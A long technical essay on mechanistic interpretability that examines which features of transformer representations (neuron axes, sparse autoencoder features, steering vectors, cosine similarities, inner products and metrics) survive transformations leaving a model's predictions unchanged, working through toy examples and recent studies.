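The layer then receives W_in RᵀRh = W_in h, as before, because RᵀR is the identity. It computes the same a, so the new residual stream is Rh + R W_out a = R(h + W_out a), which is the old one rotated by R. If we also rotate the token vectors at the input and undo the rotation at the output, the predictions stay the same, but every coordinate of the residual stream is now a mixture of the old coordinates.

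*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) makes this argument for any invertible matrix, but normalisation narrows the freedom to rotations. Before a layer uses h, it typically divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is the length of h divided by √d. Rotations preserve this number, unlike linear maps in general. Some models also subtract the average of the coordinates, which introduces a slight dependence on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model without that subtraction, then multiplied all its weights by a random rotation. The rotation changed the loss, which was about 3.02, by much less than a different random seed does.

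### Why neurons are different

Between W_in and W_out, a feedforward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1,−1) into (1,0). If we first rotate (1,−1) by a quarter turn, we get (1,1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1,−1). The results differ, so this rotation cannot be built into W_in and undone in W_out without changing what the layer computes.

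Reordering the neurons doesn't change the model's output, and neither does multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists only these two symmetries for neurons in its catalogue of the symmetries of a small ReLU transformer. The architecture therefore singles out the neurons' axes, which researchers call a *privileged basis*.

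A privileged axis need not have a single meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that individual neurons often respond to semantically diverse contexts, which is why researchers look for sparse features instead. Networks that make the same predictions can also have different neurons. For example, we can replace a neuron with two copies of itself, each with half the original output weight, without changing anything downstream. Removing one copy then has half the effect on the layer's output that removing the original neuron had.

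### Axes that come from the optimiser

Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained models, although the rotation argument suggests that none should. Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions relative to the axes, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

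Changing the normalisation did not remove the outliers. The researchers then trained a model whose layers computed in one set of axes and passed results to each other in another, with a fixed rotation in between. It performed as well as the original, but the outliers appeared only in the axes used for computation. This made rounding errors an unlikely cause and left Adam, a widely used optimiser, as the main candidate.

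Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Suppose the gradient for two weights is always (4,1). A simplified version of Adam divides each coordinate by its typical size and moves along (1,1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (3,5)/√2, and Adam again moves along (1,1), which is (1,0) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent moves along (4,1) in the old axes in both cases.

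*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, by Caples and Neuhaus, tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimiser. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which took about 16 times as many training steps to reach the same loss. The experiment isolates the effect of the optimiser well, though only in a very small model. It implies that outlier axes reflect the coordinates in which the weights were stored during training, rather than the text.

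A researcher can choose a model's axes before training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trained models with a penalty for correlations between coordinates along a randomly drawn set of axes. Seven of eight models trained successfully, and their first six layers used the chosen axes. Their scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5. This was not ordinary training, because it also imposed other geometric constraints. Oskin also compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds, after aligning them by their output layers. Their directions for the same concepts were 89.7° apart on average, about as far as random directions would be.

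### Moving a sparse autoencoder between models

If separately trained models use unrelated axes, an interpretation tool fitted to one should fail on another. McCann tested this in May 2026 with sparse autoencoders. The encoder computes how active each feature is in a vector, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, weighted by their activity.

The experiment used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each copy was trained from a different random seed. McCann trained autoencoders on the first copy at seven points in the residual stream and applied them to the other eight. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. Average scores at the seven points ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and they were negative from the end of the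 third layer onwards. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each point, to bring the two sets of activations as close together as possible. After this rotation, the same autoencoders scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations were large, about as far from the identity as random rotations would be. The squared distance between R and the identity, summed over all entries, is 2d − 2 tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation in many dimensions, tr(R) is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. The observed average was 31.99. The rotations were also no closer to a reordering of the axes than random ones would be, so most of the orientation seems to be random despite Adam's bias toward certain axes.

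Good reconstruction does not show that the features carry over. In a smaller experiment on a transformer that processes nested brackets, McCann gave an autoencoder random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. It reconstructed them with explained variance between 0.94 and 0.98, so matching the mean and covariance may be enough for a high score. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after.

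Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each model had its own autoencoder, the best-matching decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best match after a random rotation should be about 0.16. Autoencoders that start from the same random weights and change little during training could match this closely without learning the same features. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting weights affected an earlier comparison of autoencoders across the layers of Gemma 2. McCann's results are therefore good evidence that separately trained models orient their residual streams differently, but weaker evidence that they contain the same features.

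### Autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. The proportion of shared features was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

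Many unshared features had plausible interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. A good description of a feature is therefore no evidence that another training run would find it.

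The amount of agreement depends on the method. Older autoencoders, which penalise the total activity of their features, agreed more than autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Longer training increased agreement, and larger dictionaries (sets of feature directions) reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features mattered more for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. The unstable ones tended to be rare and to respond to word fragments or punctuation. In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of features could still score well.

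Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, together they occupied similar subspaces, so they were not simply noise. A simulation suggests why. The researchers built vectors in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 reliably, but each feature they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, presumably because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. For GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so we learn little about any particular feature from finding the subspace again.

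Some of the disagreement between seeds is avoidable. A standard encoder estimates all the activities in a single step, and its errors affect which directions the decoder learns. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead solve a separate optimisation problem for each vector to find a sparse set of activities that rebuilds it well. Across two vision and two language settings, their directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average for six types of autoencoder, and their activities were 35.9% more consistent. In simulations, methods that agreed more between seeds also recovered the true features better. But the simulated vectors were sparse combinations of features, and nobody knows whether the vectors in language models are too.

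### Can sparsity select a basis?

A defender of sparse features can reply that rotations and shears do not matter if only one set of directions gives a sparse description. This is true in the ideal case, where every vector is exactly h = Dz. Here the columns of D are feature directions, and z lists their activities, at most k of which are nonzero. Applying any invertible linear map M gives Mh = (MD)z, which can change the directions but leaves the same features active to the same degree.

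The description must also be unique. If Dz = Dz′, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ involves at most 2k features. If every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, then z = z′. Invertible maps preserve linear independence, so once the dictionary is known, the activities are the same in every linear copy of the model. This condition can easily fail in small spaces. With the features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the vector (2,1) has two descriptions with two active features each, 2(1,0) + (0,1) and (1,0) + (1,1).

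Real autoencoders also have to learn the dictionary and tolerate errors. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. They then give conditions under which separately trained autoencoders approximately agree up to the order and sign of their features. The main one is that, for some small δ,

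(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every z whose active features all come from two observed vectors. It excludes the example above, because the difference between the two descriptions is a nonzero z with Dz = 0. The conditions also require low reconstruction error and enough variety in which features occur together.

Both this guarantee and the usual training objective, which minimises squared error, depend on vector lengths. If M stretches one direction, errors along it count for more, so an autoencoder trained on an equivalent model may learn different features. Whitening the vectors first, as in independent component analysis, would remove this problem. Even then, the selected directions need not match the hidden causes of the text, as with Concept Component Analysis.

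### Many steering vectors with similar effects

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many other vectors would have the same effect. If they are right, the effect alone does not show that a vector represents formality.

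Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations at some layer. For a small steering strength α, adding αv changes the logits by approximately αJv. The *null space* of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation. The null space has d − rank(J) dimensions. If this number is at least one, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions are equivalent.

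The diversity condition rules this out at the final layer, where the rows of J are the token vectors. Their differences span the space, so only the zero vector leaves all the log-odds unchanged. In the toy model, for example, no other vector has the same effect on the logits as (0,1). At earlier layers, J varies with the context, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every context of interest.

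Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added random perpendicular vectors of length one, and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average difference in scores was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. A small difference could also mean that neither vector changed the score much.

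The evidence for a large null space is weaker. The researchers report that it takes up about 94% of Llama's dimensions and 86% of Qwen's, but their formula gives about 99% and 93% for effective ranks of 57 and 139. More importantly, they estimated these ranks from how activations varied across 200 prompts, not from J. With one vector per prompt, the activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear to be in the null space whatever J was.

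Changes in the logits also show that the perpendicular vectors do not lie in the null space. When these vectors were as long as the steering vector, adding them shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The outputs therefore differed, even if the classifiers could barely distinguish them. The experiments do show that a trait score is too coarse to single out one direction, so the fact that adding v makes the text formal does not establish that v is the model's representation of formality.

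### What an intervention establishes

The best reply to all these arguments is that many interpretability claims are only about the network being studied. If setting a neuron to zero stops a network from completing a certain kind of sentence, that is a causal fact about the network, and it remains true even if a rotated copy exists. That fact may be all someone needs to monitor or edit that network.

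In the toy model, the effect of setting a coordinate to zero depends on the choice of coordinates. Setting the second coordinate of the context (2,1) to zero gives (2,0), with logits of 2 for "king" and "queen" and −2 for "man" and "woman". "King" and "queen" are now equally probable, and "king" is still e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "man". In the sheared copy, the same operation turns (3,1) into (3,0), with logits of 3, 3, −3 and −3. "King" and "queen" are again equally probable, but "king" is now e⁶, or about 403, times as probable as "man". Removing only the gender difference in the copy takes a different operation, which sends (3,1) to (2,0).

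Replies that appeal to the architecture extend further, but only to networks of the same kind. ReLU makes neurons special in any network that uses it, but doesn't determine what they respond to. Agreement between autoencoders has a narrower scope, because Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, kept the language model fixed. A feature that reappears in 95 autoencoders trained on one GPT-2 is a reproducible fact about that GPT-2. Showing that it belongs to the architecture or the training data would require finding it in separately trained models, as McCann tried to do. A claim about every model with the same predictions also needs a theorem, and the linear theorem covers only the final layer.

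Some claims are about a network's algorithm, not its coordinates. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they create variants of each by altering components that do not matter for the task, then check whether they can tell from a variant's representations which network it came from. Their similarity measure allows linear maps, so the comparison does not depend on the choice of axes.

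They tried the method on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, each had 100 implementations, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. So networks with different neurons and axes can all sort the list, but their answers alone don't show that they sort, because a network that counts can give the same answers.

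## Claims about angles, distances and cosine similarity

Rotating the axes can change every neuron's value but doesn't change the angles between vectors, so claims about similarity avoid some of the problems with claims about neurons. But similarity claims depend on a metric, and the maps that leave a next-token predictor's predictions unchanged can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it.

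The most common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers often read a high value as a sign that two words or texts have similar meanings. In the toy model with four words, the shear changes these values without changing any prediction:

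| Pair | Cosine in the original | Cosine in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| "king" and "queen" | 0 | 0.45 |
| "king" and "man" | 0 | −0.45 |
| "king" and "woman" | −1 | −1 |
| Gender difference and royalty difference | 0 | −0.71 |

For example, the copy's vectors for "king" and "queen" are (1,0) and (1,−2). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are 1 and √5, so their cosine is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The last row gives the angle between "king" minus "queen" and "king" minus "man", which is 90° in the original and 135° in the copy. Someone who studied only the copy might report that the model represents a king as more like a queen than like a man.

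Distances change too. The word farthest from "king" is "woman" in the original but "man" in the copy, where "woman" and "queen" are equally close to "king". Cosines can change even without a shear. Adding (10,0) to all four original token vectors leaves the predictions the same, but all six cosines between words then lie between 0.97 and 1.

Yao and colleagues list which measurements each kind of map preserves. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines between directions, while rotations and shifts preserve distances but scaling does not. They also observe that the usual definitions of a linear representation, such as a constant offset between paired words, don't require a metric. Researchers rely on a metric when they report a cosine as evidence that a representation is linear.

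### Arbitrary cosines in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised the problem for recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, so that the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. Write the user vectors as the rows of a matrix P and the item vectors as the rows of Q. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

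(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PQᵀ,

so stretching the users' coordinates and shrinking the items' coordinates to match leaves every prediction the same. If training penalises only the size of the product PQᵀ, it cannot favour one choice of D over another. Steck and colleagues show that when there are as many dimensions as items, one choice makes every item perpendicular to every other, so that each item is similar only to itself. Other choices give quite different similarities. The researchers discuss diagonal matrices, but a training objective that depends only on the product allows any invertible matrix, as the objective for next-token predictors does.

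They illustrated this with simulated data, in which 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items from five groups. Three rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were alike.

If training instead penalises the squared lengths of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, only rotations remain, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. The toy model gives a reason to doubt it, because a penalty can make the angle between the gender and royalty differences depend on how common the contexts are, even when the probabilities in each context stay the same. Suppose we penalise the squared length of each token vector once and that of each context vector as often as the context occurs. If the contexts (2,1) and (−1,2) occur equally often, the version with the smallest penalty has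 the original angles. If the first occurs 16 times as often as the second, the version with the smallest penalty has a cosine of about 0.51 between the two differences.

Cain's March 2026 experiments show the size of the effect in trained image classifiers. For the network that recognised digits, the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The average Jaccard overlap between the two lists (the number of images on both divided by the number on either) was 0.72. Cain concludes that about 28% of the neighbours changed, but lists of ten with this overlap share more than eight images, so the true figure is nearer 16%. The network trained on small photographs had a similar overlap and an average change in cosine of 0.05.

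Cain then varied the strength of the distortion. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour. These figures depend on the matrices Cain chose and don't measure how much separately trained networks differ. Picozzi's comparison of independently trained language models is better evidence of that.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that training does not determine an inner product for language models. They proposed choosing a *causal inner product*, in which the directions of *causally separable* concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination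 of the two, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

Checking this for every pair of concepts would be impractical. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is independent of its value for any separable concept. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v,

where u and v are differences between token vectors and Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally.

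Unlike the ordinary dot product, this quantity is the same in every equivalent model. Token differences change to M⁻ᵀu and M⁻ᵀv, and the inverse covariance changes to M Cov(g)⁻¹ Mᵀ, so the matrices cancel:

uᵀM⁻¹ · M Cov(g)⁻¹ Mᵀ · M⁻ᵀv = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v.

In the original toy model, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the causal inner product is the dot product. In the copy, the covariance matrix is [[1,−1],[−1,2]], with inverse [[2,1],[1,1]]. Multiplying the royalty difference (2,−2) by this inverse gives (2,0), whose dot product with the gender difference (0,2) is 0. The causal inner product therefore recovers the right angle between the two differences, and it recovers the other original angles too.

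The inverse covariance also converts token directions into context directions. In the copy, it turns the gender difference (0,2) into (2,2), which is parallel to (1,1), the copy's gender direction for contexts.

However, the result depends on how we weight the tokens. If "king" has weight 1/2 and the other three words have weight 1/6 each, the covariance matrix of the original vectors is [[8/9,2/9],[2/9,8/9]]. The gender and royalty differences then have a cosine of −0.25, an angle of about 104°. Park, Choe and Veitch choose equal weights because words in real text may have correlations unrelated to which concepts can vary freely. But giving each vocabulary entry equal weight can still weight words unequally, because a vocabulary often contains several versions of a word, for example with and without a capital letter. Three entries for "king" with the same vector, and one entry for each other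 word, would produce the weights of 1/2 and 1/6.

Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular still leaves d numbers undetermined, one scale for each of d separable directions, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for setting them. In the toy model, counting royalty four times as heavily as gender in the inner product would keep the two differences perpendicular but raise the cosine between "king" and "queen" from 0 to 0.6. The requirement therefore supports claims about which concepts are perpendicular better than claims about which words are similar.

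Park, Choe and Veitch tested their inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts such as gender, verb tense and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, except related ones such as different verb forms. When they added the converted gender direction to the model's final representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most probable next word. In similar contexts, adding this direction hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

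Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this inner product makes almost everything perpendicular. They experimented on Gemma-2B, the model studied in a later paper that applied the same inner product to hierarchies of concepts. Directions for joy were nearly perpendicular to those for sadness, although one might expect them to be opposite. Directions for categories filled with random objects were also nearly perpendicular, and the pattern also appeared when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. The cosines between random vectors in n dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

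Near-perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The similarities between related concepts are more informative, but some may come from shared words. Many of the concepts' word pairs share one side, such as the base form of a verb or the French word in a translation, and if a, b and c are independent random vectors of equal length, a − c and b − c have a cosine of about 0.5. The steering test adds no independent evidence. Adding αCov(g)⁻¹v to a context changes the log-odds between two words by α times the causal inner product of v with the difference between the words' vectors. "King" and "king" keep their relative odds because their difference is nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, which the first test already measured.

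### Metrics from predicted probabilities

Instead of counting every token equally, we can weight each token by the probability that the model gives it in a particular context. This leads to *information geometry*, which measures a change in a model by the change in its predictions. If a small vector δ moves the context representation f, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

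½ δᵀ Cov_f(g) δ,

where Cov_f(g) is the covariance of the token vectors under the probabilities at f. The matrix Cov_f(g) defines the Fisher–Rao metric on context vectors, and the matrices M and M⁻¹ cancel here as they did before. There is also a reason to prefer it. Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi invokes, establishes that it is the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that is invariant under transformations preserving statistical information. Picozzi extended the formula to earlier layers and compared its predictions with the measured effects of small changes to activations in 11 models. Over 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

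This metric varies from context to context. At the toy context (2,1), "king" already has most of the probability, and a small step along the royalty axis changes the predictions less than an equal step along the gender axis. At (−1,2), the royalty step changes them more. The angle between the directions (1,1) and (1,−1) is therefore about 135° at the first context and 45° at the second. Each angle is the same in every equivalent model, but no single angle between the two directions holds across contexts.

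The midpoint between two contexts depends on which coordinates are averaged. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes each context with two sets of coordinates, its vector f and the average token vector under its predicted distribution. Averaging the f vectors of two contexts favours tokens that both contexts make probable. Averaging the predicted token vectors gives something closer to a mixture of the two distributions. For the toy contexts (2,1) and (−1,2), "king" has a probability of about 70% at the first midpoint and 51% at the second. Equivalent models agree on both numbers, so invariance does not determine which point is halfway in meaning.

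The same paper uses the two sets of coordinates to correct a common steering method, which adds the weights of a linear probe to a context vector. Probe weights transform like token vectors rather than context vectors, so this sum has different effects in equivalent models. In the original toy model, the probe (1,0) detects royalty, and adding it to (2,1) gives (3,1), which makes royal words more probable without changing the odds between male and female words. In the copy, the corresponding probe is (1,−1), and adding it to (3,1) gives (4,0), which removes the gender preference by making "king" and "queen" equally probable. Park and colleagues instead add the probe weights to the average token vector, then find the context vector that predicts the result. They prove that this changes the predictions as little as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a given change in the probe's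 output. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, their method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to".

A similar approach works inside a transformer's attention mechanism, which scores earlier positions in the text by the dot product of a "query" vector with a "key" vector. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying the keys by an invertible matrix and the queries by its inverse transpose leaves the scores unchanged. Some models encode positions by rotating these vectors, which allows fewer matrices but still enough to change the cosine similarities between keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore discard the keys of different tokens in two models that otherwise compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest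 measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in score when one replaces the other, which is the same in equivalent models.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, study models that generate data from continuous hidden variables. They measure a path between two hidden values by the length of the path it traces among the generated data. They prove that the shortest such path has the same length in every equivalent model, provided that different hidden values generate different data and some smoothness conditions hold. Straight-line distances between hidden values are identifiable only if the generated surface has no curvature. The researchers also trained 30 image models from different starting weights on each of two datasets, and the shortest-path distances between 100 fixed pairs of images varied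 less from model to model than straight-line distances did.

Their method starts from a metric on the data. They argue that most data come with units of measurement that suggest one, but words have no units. For a language model, the obvious substitute is a metric on predicted distributions, such as Fisher–Rao, which measures how similar the predictions are rather than how similar the meanings are. Two contexts that both make "Paris" almost certain are close under such a metric, even if one is about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Treaty of Versailles.

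### What normalisation fixes

Defenders of cosine similarity can reply that real language models are more constrained than next-token predictors in general. Their last step before the output is usually a normalisation that gives every context vector the same length. Most shears would make the lengths unequal, so two models that both normalise may be unable to differ by a shear.

To make this precise, let u be the normalised vector of a context, with |u|² = d, and let the final representation be f = Γu. Here Γ is an invertible matrix of gains, which in practice is diagonal and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Suppose that two models of this form make the same predictions, satisfy the diversity condition and have no token biases. The linear theorem gives f′ = Mf, and therefore

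u′ = Γ′⁻¹MΓu = Nu.

Both u and u′ have squared length d, so uᵀNᵀNu = uᵀu. Writing S for NᵀN − I, we get

uᵀSu = 0 for every context.

The left side is the sum of the products of matching entries of S and uuᵀ. If the matrices uuᵀ span all symmetric d × d matrices, then S is a weighted sum of them. The sum of the squares of S's entries must then be zero, so S = 0 and NᵀN = I. N is therefore orthogonal, and every angle and distance between normalised context vectors is the same in both models. The angles between token differences are also the same, once we multiply each difference by the transpose of its model's gain matrix.

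The spanning condition requires at least d(d + 1)/2 contexts, or 295,296 for a model with 768 dimensions. There are far more possible texts than that, but their vectors must also be varied enough. If the only normalised vectors in two dimensions were (1,1), (1,−1) and their opposites, we could multiply the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5. The lengths would stay at √2, but the angle between (1,1) and (1,−1) would fall from 90° to 60°. A single context at (√2,0) would rule this out, because its length would change. With token biases, the vectors must not all lie on a quadric surface (the family that includes ellipsoids and cones) other than the sphere. If they meet this condition, shifts are ruled out too.

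Two papers use the same geometry for other purposes. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that normalisation places a model's logits on an ellipsoid, which can be used to identify the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes this ellipsoid with a single quadratic equation and treats it as information that an attacker could extract from the logits.

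The argument applies to u, not directly to f. With gains of 2 and 1, the perpendicular vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) become (2,1) and (2,−1), which have a cosine of 0.6. A researcher who reports a cosine between contexts must therefore say whether it was computed before or after the gains. The argument also depends on the form of normalisation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm, an older method, as subtracting each vector's average coordinate and then applying the kind of normalisation described above. The subtraction confines the vectors to a space of d − 1 dimensions, so the argument holds only within that space.

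The class of allowed transformations also depends on how the architecture is described. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) absorbs the gains into the next weight matrix, so any rotation of the residual stream is allowed. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains separate and requires the same orthogonal map to apply to the vectors before and after them. If the gains are all different, only reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates are allowed. Both classes preserve cosines, but whether a particular axis is special depends on the description.

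Two models can have nearly the same angles between their hidden states and still make different predictions. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, restored the hidden states of a corrupted language model until their pattern of similarities almost matched that of the intact model, with a score of about 0.99 out of 1. The restored model's perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the intact model's. Training it to match the intact model's output probabilities brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the intact model's, without improving the match between hidden states.

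The normalisation argument fixes a metric relative to an architecture. The text alone does not determine that metric, because nothing about language requires all context vectors to have the same length. A change of coordinates turns a normalised model into one that gives the same probabilities but has context vectors of unequal lengths. Someone who knew only those probabilities could still discover that the context vectors lie on an ellipsoid, but would need a reason from outside the text to treat it as a sphere. The metric also need not agree with the causal inner product, which changes when the vocabulary gains extra spellings of "king", even if every context vector keeps its length.

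## Tokens as labels for hidden variables

Models that make the same predictions can have different axes, lengths and angles, but they must have the same tokens. The linear theorem compares the vectors that two models give to the same context and the same token, so "king" in one model corresponds to "king" in the other from the start. This suggests giving each direction a meaning by naming it after the tokens it makes more probable.

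In the toy model, the step (0,1) in the original and the step (1,1) in the sheared copy change the odds of male against female words in the same way. For example, both raise log [p(king | x)/p(queen | x)] by 2. A researcher could therefore speak of "the direction that favours male words" in both models, regardless of their bases and metrics. The name also fixes the sign, which independent component analysis leaves undetermined, because a direction that raises the odds of "king" against "queen" is easy to distinguish from one that lowers them.

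This much is correct, and it lets us describe directions in every equivalent model with the same words. It does not establish whether the direction represents a hidden variable called gender.

### Exchanging "male" and "female"

The latent-variable model of Liu and colleagues, in which hidden states c generate both the context and the next token, does not supply the names. Let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of the hidden states, and give each state c the probabilities that used to belong to σ(c):

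p′(c) = p(σ(c)), p′(x | c) = p(x | σ(c)), p′(y | c) = p(y | σ(c)).

The probability of a context followed by a token is then

Σ p′(x | c) p′(y | c) p′(c) = Σ p(x | σ(c)) p(y | σ(c)) p(σ(c)) = p(x, y),

because the second sum has the same terms as the original one in a different order.

Suppose there are only two states, "male" with probability 0.6 and "female" with probability 0.4. The context "He is the" has probability 0.02 given "male" and 0.001 given "female", and "king" has probability 0.05 given "male" and 0.01 given "female". The joint probability of the context and "king" is 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000604. If we exchange the two names in all three distributions, "female" has the probabilities 0.6, 0.02 and 0.05, and "male" has 0.4, 0.001 and 0.01. The sum is still 0.000604, and the joint probability of every other context and token is also unchanged.

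The theorem about hidden variables has the same symmetry. It refers to each state only by an index i, and swapping two states also swaps their columns in the matrix A and their log-probabilities, so f(x) does not change. In the toy model, the second coordinate of f(x) was half the log-odds of male over female. After the swap, it has the same value but is half the log-odds of female over male.

We can define "male" as whichever hidden value makes "king" more probable than "queen". This rule selects the value with the probabilities 0.6, 0.02 and 0.05 under either naming, so exchanging the names no longer matters. But the label then comes entirely from the tokens. The rule works only if suitable tokens exist, and we learn what the value means only if we know what the tokens mean.

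### Hidden variables with no token of their own

Many of the variables researchers want to find have no suitable token. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a speaker's intent, tone and implicit connotations, which can shape a sentence without appearing in it.

After "The service was", a sarcastic review may make "great" more probable than "awful", but so may a sincere review by a happy customer. A direction that raises the probability of "great" relative to "awful" could therefore represent sarcasm, satisfaction or a mixture of the two. Other tokens may help distinguish them, and a linear probe for sarcasm would combine the log-odds of many tokens. This combination has the same value in every equivalent model, but no single token is a label for it, and someone has to decide whether "sarcasm" is the right description.

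Even the log-odds of "king" versus "queen" do not always reflect gender. In chess commentary, they may depend on which piece is under attack. The log-odds compare two tokens in a particular context, and different hidden variables may be responsible for them in different contexts.

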